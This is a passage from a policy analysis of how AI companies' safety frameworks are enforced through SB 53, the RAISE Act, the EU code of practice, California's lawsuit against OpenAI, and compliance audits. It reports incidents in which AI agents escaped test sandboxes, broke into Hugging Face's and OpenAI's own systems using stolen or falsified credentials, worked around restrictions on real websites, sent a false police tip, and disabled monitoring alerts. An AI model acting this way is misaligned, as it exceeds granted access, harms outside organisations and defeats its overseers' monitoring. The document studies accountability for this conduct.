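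The second description of Critical, which refers to novel strategies and high-level goals, fits the incident better than the first. The public evidence doesn't settle whether it applies, because that depends on how well defended Hugging Face was. The answer matters less in practice than the argument suggests, because after the incident OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which is close to what a halt would have required for that model. But OpenAI has not published a finding with reasons, from which outsiders could have learned how it will interpret the threshold next time.

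By November, OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If so, it had closed the gap in monitoring.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, affected real systems. In July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

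In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

These actions do not appear to have broken any sentence in Anthropic's policy. The threshold for misaligned AI systems concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, and a false tip to the police falls far short of that. For models at this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports, and it did so in August. The policy sets no deadline for noticing that a model has misbehaved or for telling the people affected.

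The closest thing to a relevant duty covers the safeguards Anthropic describes in a Risk Report. Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. If Claude bypassed a restriction that the August report had presented as effective, Anthropic should say so in the next report, due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic can breach this duty only by failing to report a noteworthy change or deviation.

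Anthropic probably kept to its framework even though its models did things it clearly did not want. Unlike OpenAI's critics, Anthropic's critics could not quote a rule about internal safeguards, partly because the company's February 2026 rewrite of its framework replaced many duties to act with duties to report. A company can improve its record on congruence by promising less in this way.

### What outsiders can't observe

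The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the agents got into another company's servers and that company noticed. From 13 to 19 July, agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own systems. If they had done only that, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI to tell them. The law would not have required it to, since OpenAI had no duty to report even the attack that reached another company, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) indicate in their title, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was entirely foreseeable.

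Many promises in the frameworks concern things outsiders can't see, such as whether OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report before using a model heavily inside the company, or what its Safety Advisory Group was told. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators of a serious incident would need, among other things, to run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR had some of this access at OpenAI, for a fixed period and on the company's terms.

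In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these earlier commitments into a detailed scoring rubric. They graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its behaviour, so the grades depend heavily on disclosure.

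OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. These scores measure how far the public can confirm that companies kept their word, which is usually less than what the companies did. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Those eleven large technology companies probably did something to protect their models from theft, but a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as a company with none. The researchers therefore recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

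A list of breaches also favors companies that disclose less. OpenAI scored highest in this study, yet it has the most disputed cases here. The Midas Project could challenge GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published a note about its safeguards, and critics caught xAI exceeding its honesty limit because xAI published the score. Anthropic's 2024 lapses are known only because Anthropic reported them. Signatories of the Seoul commitments that never published a framework have no recorded breaches of one, but this is not evidence that they are more trustworthy.

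Anyone who counts breaches should therefore first ask how much each company disclosed. Critics should also avoid punishing candour so heavily that companies stop being candid. METR acknowledged that this worry affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing the Hugging Face report, though it stood by its conclusions.

### Who judges compliance inside the company

Because outsiders see so little, an employee is often the first person able to notice a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both have procedures for employees who think the company has broken its framework:

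| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Whoever OpenAI's general policy on raising concerns provides for | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| What the company must do | Track it and investigate "appropriately" | Investigate promptly and document the findings |
| If the report proves correct | Take proportionate corrective action | Take proportionate corrective action |
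| What the board hears | The clause does not say | A quarterly update on all reports, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach with a material safety risk |
| What the public hears | The clause does not say | Anthropic "may" give notice of a confirmed breach with a material safety risk |

Anthropic's procedure is better in nearly every respect. Staff can report anonymously, the company promises to protect them from retaliation, and at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. That last rule matters because a complaint about a model may well concern a decision the officer approved.

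Anthropic's yearly outside review is a weaker check because it covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and sent them to the right people, but not check whether the monitoring the reports describe works.

In July OpenAI promised to take its review of the Hugging Face incident to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its public account in August doesn't report what either body concluded about compliance. Outsiders also aren't sure who does the daily work, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

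Under either framework, the public may never hear about an internal finding, even if it leads to a repaired system, a disciplined employee or a difficult board meeting. Anthropic already has to compile the reports for its board every quarter, so it could publish how many it received and how many proved correct without naming anyone or revealing a security flaw. OpenAI also tracks its reports and could do the same.

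## Laws, lawsuits and audits that could enforce the frameworks

A company that investigates its own breaches also decides the consequences. Laws, lawsuits and audits can each give part of that decision to an outsider.

### SB 53 turns a published promise into a legal duty

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and risks from models used only inside the company. The law leaves the content to the company, so a framework with one very high threshold could satisfy it.

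Several further duties support the main one:

- The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk.
- It may redact these documents to protect things like trade secrets and security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.
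- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

These duties help most with publicity and congruence. Under SB 53, Google probably could not have delayed the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a product open to everyone is unlikely to fit that description.

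The law protects stability much less, and it does not protect prospectivity at all. A company may loosen a threshold, apply the new wording the same day, and explain the change a month later.

California's SB 53 could have done more to make the frameworks clear. The July 2025 draft would have required developers to describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The final law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject.

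Legislators also narrowed the duty to report incidents. Developers have 15 days to tell the governor's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, so OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. The July 2025 draft also covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which might well have included the attack.

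Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so an outsider who thinks a company has broken its framework has to persuade that office to act. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, but no penalty under the law appears to have followed by early December. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher thinks does little to deter a company worth $730 billion, as OpenAI was at the time. This is equivalent to a $1 fine for a household with $730,000. The publicity around a court case might hurt the company more than the fine.

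### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act requires much the same of large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. An office that routinely reads frameworks may notice problems that a busy attorney general would miss.

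The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 before signing it that December. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published a month earlier, gives them one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company outside the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

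Signatories have less freedom over what their frameworks contain than they do in California. They must all assess the same four risks, which is why OpenAI's second framework includes harmful manipulation. They must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also use independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. These rules improve clarity and prospectivity, although each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

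Under the code, the regulator learns more than the public. A signatory sends its full framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of adopting it, and a report on each model by the time of release. The public may get only a summary. The code also calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's model. This seems to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, at least if a released model took part.

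Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

### California sues OpenAI under older law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit company, on 16 November.

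The title page of the complaint cites two statutes, and neither is SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other lets officials sue to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares, and dates from 1872. SB 53 is also missing from the grounds listed by Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong:

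- Deception: OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its models, and its agents got into other organisations' systems by impersonation and with stolen or falsified credentials.
- Unfairness: OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.
- Public nuisance: the break-ins obstructed people's use of their property, and OpenAI's practices endanger anyone in California with a device connected to the internet.

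California also alleges that OpenAI withheld information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Attorney General also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

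Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the nuisance. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also said it had notified affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint contradicts Pusateri's claim that the company had engaged constructively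 with Bonta's office. His statement did not explain the difference between the figures of 80 and 27 incidents.

### Why not use SB 53?

Bonta relied on older statutes even though he had a newer law that expressly requires OpenAI to follow its framework and carries a maximum penalty per violation 400 times as high. Several reasons probably explain his choice.

By July 2026, OpenAI had designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. That document mainly covers released models and contains few firm duties, so it would have been hard to show that OpenAI had violated it by testing unreleased models. SB 53's ban on misleading statements has a good-faith exception, but under the Unfair Competition Law the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive people, whatever the company intended.

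The smaller penalty can also add up, because courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The courts had counted misleading brochures and other communications one by one.

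OpenAI's voluntary framework still matters to the case. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring people that it had robust monitoring and secure test environments. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the complaint faults OpenAI for lacking the continuous monitoring described in its *Preparedness Framework*.

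Deception law therefore helps with consistency in a way that SB 53 does not. Much depends under SB 53 on which document a company has designated, but any public statement can count under the Unfair Competition Law, including a promise in a voluntary policy or a blog post. A company that advertises its strict document can't defend itself against a deception claim by pointing out that it gave the state a weaker one.

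However, a company that made no promises would not have deceived anyone. Claims of unfairness and nuisance could still apply, because they concern the danger itself rather than what the company said about it. But they are weaker on clarity and prospectivity. Nobody could have learned from an 1872 nuisance statute how closely to monitor an AI agent during a hacking test, so a court would have to decide that after the attack.

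An order against OpenAI would also bind only OpenAI. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is in effect an objection about generality, and he has a point, since Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. But similar conduct by another company isn't a defence.

Four advocacy groups had filed a broader lawsuit four days earlier. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of having no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they can't reliably control. Much of their opening argument consists of the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. Private groups can't sue under SB 53, but they can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they show that they themselves lost money or property,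 a requirement added by a 2004 ballot measure. That may be difficult here.

Lawsuits are also slow. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's post, thought California's case was unlikely to have any effect in time unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. Vinyas found the orders that Bonta requested "somewhat underspecified". Other states suing OpenAI have made more specific requests, such as that it disclose incidents or halt new development until third parties have verified the safeguards.

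Another danger is that companies will learn to disclose less. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it should not publish such findings. The subpoena counters this by letting the state demand facts a company has chosen not to disclose. In Bovens's terms, Bonta's office, unlike METR and the Midas Project, is a forum that can insist on an answer.

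### Yearly audits of compliance

Audits are meant to find breaches before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic has promised yearly outside reviews of its procedures since October 2024, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published the results of any. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports assessed the evidence about risk rather than the company's procedures.

An auditor of OpenAI's framework might begin by listing every duty that a High model triggers. For each release, the auditor would ask for the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, check that the Safety Advisory Group received them before leadership decided, and interview a sample of the staff involved. Such an audit would mainly improve congruence. It could also improve clarity, because an honest auditor would have to list the duties that are too vague to test.

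The Assembly committee proposed something like this for SB 53. Its amendments would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give enough AI auditors time to set up in business. The final law has no such requirement. Gallagher reports that a new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is starting to build the methods auditors would need.

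The EU already requires this kind of audit for the largest online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, they must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with their legal duties and with any commitments they made under voluntary codes of conduct. The auditor gives a positive or negative opinion, and the platform must publish the report along with its response. Under a similar law for safety frameworks, the public would at least learn whether the audit had taken place and what it found.

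An audit limited to procedures can miss the most important failures. In 2012 Facebook agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission to have outsiders assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Anthropic's yearly review is also limited to procedures and has the same weakness.

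### Accounting separates the standard from the company

Gallagher doubts that auditing Anthropic's compliance framework would prove much, because an audit can only be as strict as the standard it applies.

Financial accounting deals with this by giving different jobs to different bodies. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an independent nonprofit, writes the rules for company accounts. Each company prepares its accounts under those rules, and an outside firm audits them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board and can sue companies. Since 2002, another body has inspected the auditors. This reform followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned large consulting fees from it.

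An AI company that defines "High" or "highly capable" for itself, and then reports that its models fall short, is much like a company that sets its own definition of revenue. Such a company might count orders that customers had not yet paid for, follow that definition perfectly and pass every audit, but investors could not compare its sales with anyone else's.

An independent standard-setter could improve companies' results on nearly all of the eight tests. It would use one definition for every company, consult publicly before changing it, and set a date for the change to take effect. It would also ease the problem of one company stopping alone, because its rivals would face the same duty. A standard alone would do little for congruence, which is why accounting also needs auditors and a regulator.

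The comparison with accounting has limits. Accountants could draw on centuries of bookkeeping practice, and they mostly count things that have already happened. A standard-setter for AI would have to define dangers that nobody has yet measured well.

Gallagher also describes regulatory markets, a looser arrangement proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Those bodies would compete for AI companies' business, which should encourage better methods, but they might also compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose products they rated, gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008. The government would therefore have to revoke the licences of bodies that were too lenient.

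### Do these laws reward weak promises?

A law that makes companies follow their own rules is easiest to follow for those that promise least. Since 2004, for example, California has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and comply with it. Many companies responded with long policies that let them do almost anything with the data. OpenAI and Anthropic have now each given California a framework with fewer firm duties than its voluntary one.

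The most serious objection to SB 53 is that it gives companies an incentive to avoid writing any commitment they could violate, and higher fines would strengthen that incentive. A legal minimum would help, since no company could promise less than that. The EU code comes closer to setting one than SB 53 does, but its signatories still set their own limits on risk.

Deception suits don't solve the problem either. They deter a company from claiming safeguards it doesn't have, but it can avoid a suit by keeping quiet about its safeguards.

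Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that legislators should set such a minimum. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which are best. Ball would rather have technologists take the lead.

Anthropic's 2023 threshold for models that can copy themselves gives Ball some support, since the company downgraded it to a checkpoint about a year later. If a legislature had written that threshold into law, developers might still be spending money on it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had a related worry in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He accepted that safety protocols were necessary,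 but wrote that regulation had to "keep pace with the technology itself". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told KQED that SB 53 was meant to be a meaningful law that Newsom would sign.

Ball's argument is strong against fixed test scores and lists of required safeguards, but it has little force against formal requirements. A legislator doesn't need to know which abilities will be dangerous in 2028 to require that a company give notice before loosening a threshold, state which of two conflicting documents prevails, or publish its auditor's findings.

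Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August OpenAI urged California to adopt more prescriptive rules, requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought they might also be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold reduces this problem, because a start-up with sales below $500 million doesn't have to publish a framework.

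Courts could also strike down duties to publish. xAI is challenging a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law violates the Constitution by forcing it to give up trade secrets and compelling it to speak. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. But Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says that legal experts fear an appeal ruling could undo other transparency laws already in force. SB 53 would be an obvious target because publication is central to it.

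Congress could replace this patchwork with a national regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer on 4 December 2026, describes three major proposals, none yet law, that would create one in the Commerce Department and give it the power to block dangerous models.

The table compares how each remedy would affect each test. The audit column shows the effect if the company must publish the results, and the last column shows the effect if a regulator makes the standards binding on all large developers.

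| Test | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code | Suits over deception or nuisance | Yearly compliance audits | Independent standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Some help: the duties cover all frontier models, but each company writes its own rules | Helps: signatories assess the same four risks | Little: an order binds only the defendant | Some help: auditors can compare how a company treated its models | Helps |
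| Publicity | Helps | Helps the regulator more than the public | Helps: the state can demand evidence | Helps | Helps |
| Prospectivity | No help | Some help: companies define a tier their model has not reached | May harm: a court decides afterwards what was reasonable | Some help: auditors can check the order of events | Helps |
| Clarity | May harm: a vague rule is safer for the company | Some help: tiers must be measurable | Little, until courts have decided several cases | Some help: auditors can identify duties they can't test | Helps |
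| Consistency | May harm: companies have written a second document | No help | Helps: every public promise counts | Helps only if the audit covers all the company's documents | Helps |
| Possibility of compliance | Little: rivals may promise less | Some help: rivals in the EU share some duties | Little | No help | Helps: rivals must meet the same standard |
| Stability | Little: reasons come up to 30 days after a change | Little: companies record changes and reasons but can still make them | No help | Little | Helps |
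| Congruence | Helps | Helps | Helps, but slowly | Helps | Little without auditors |
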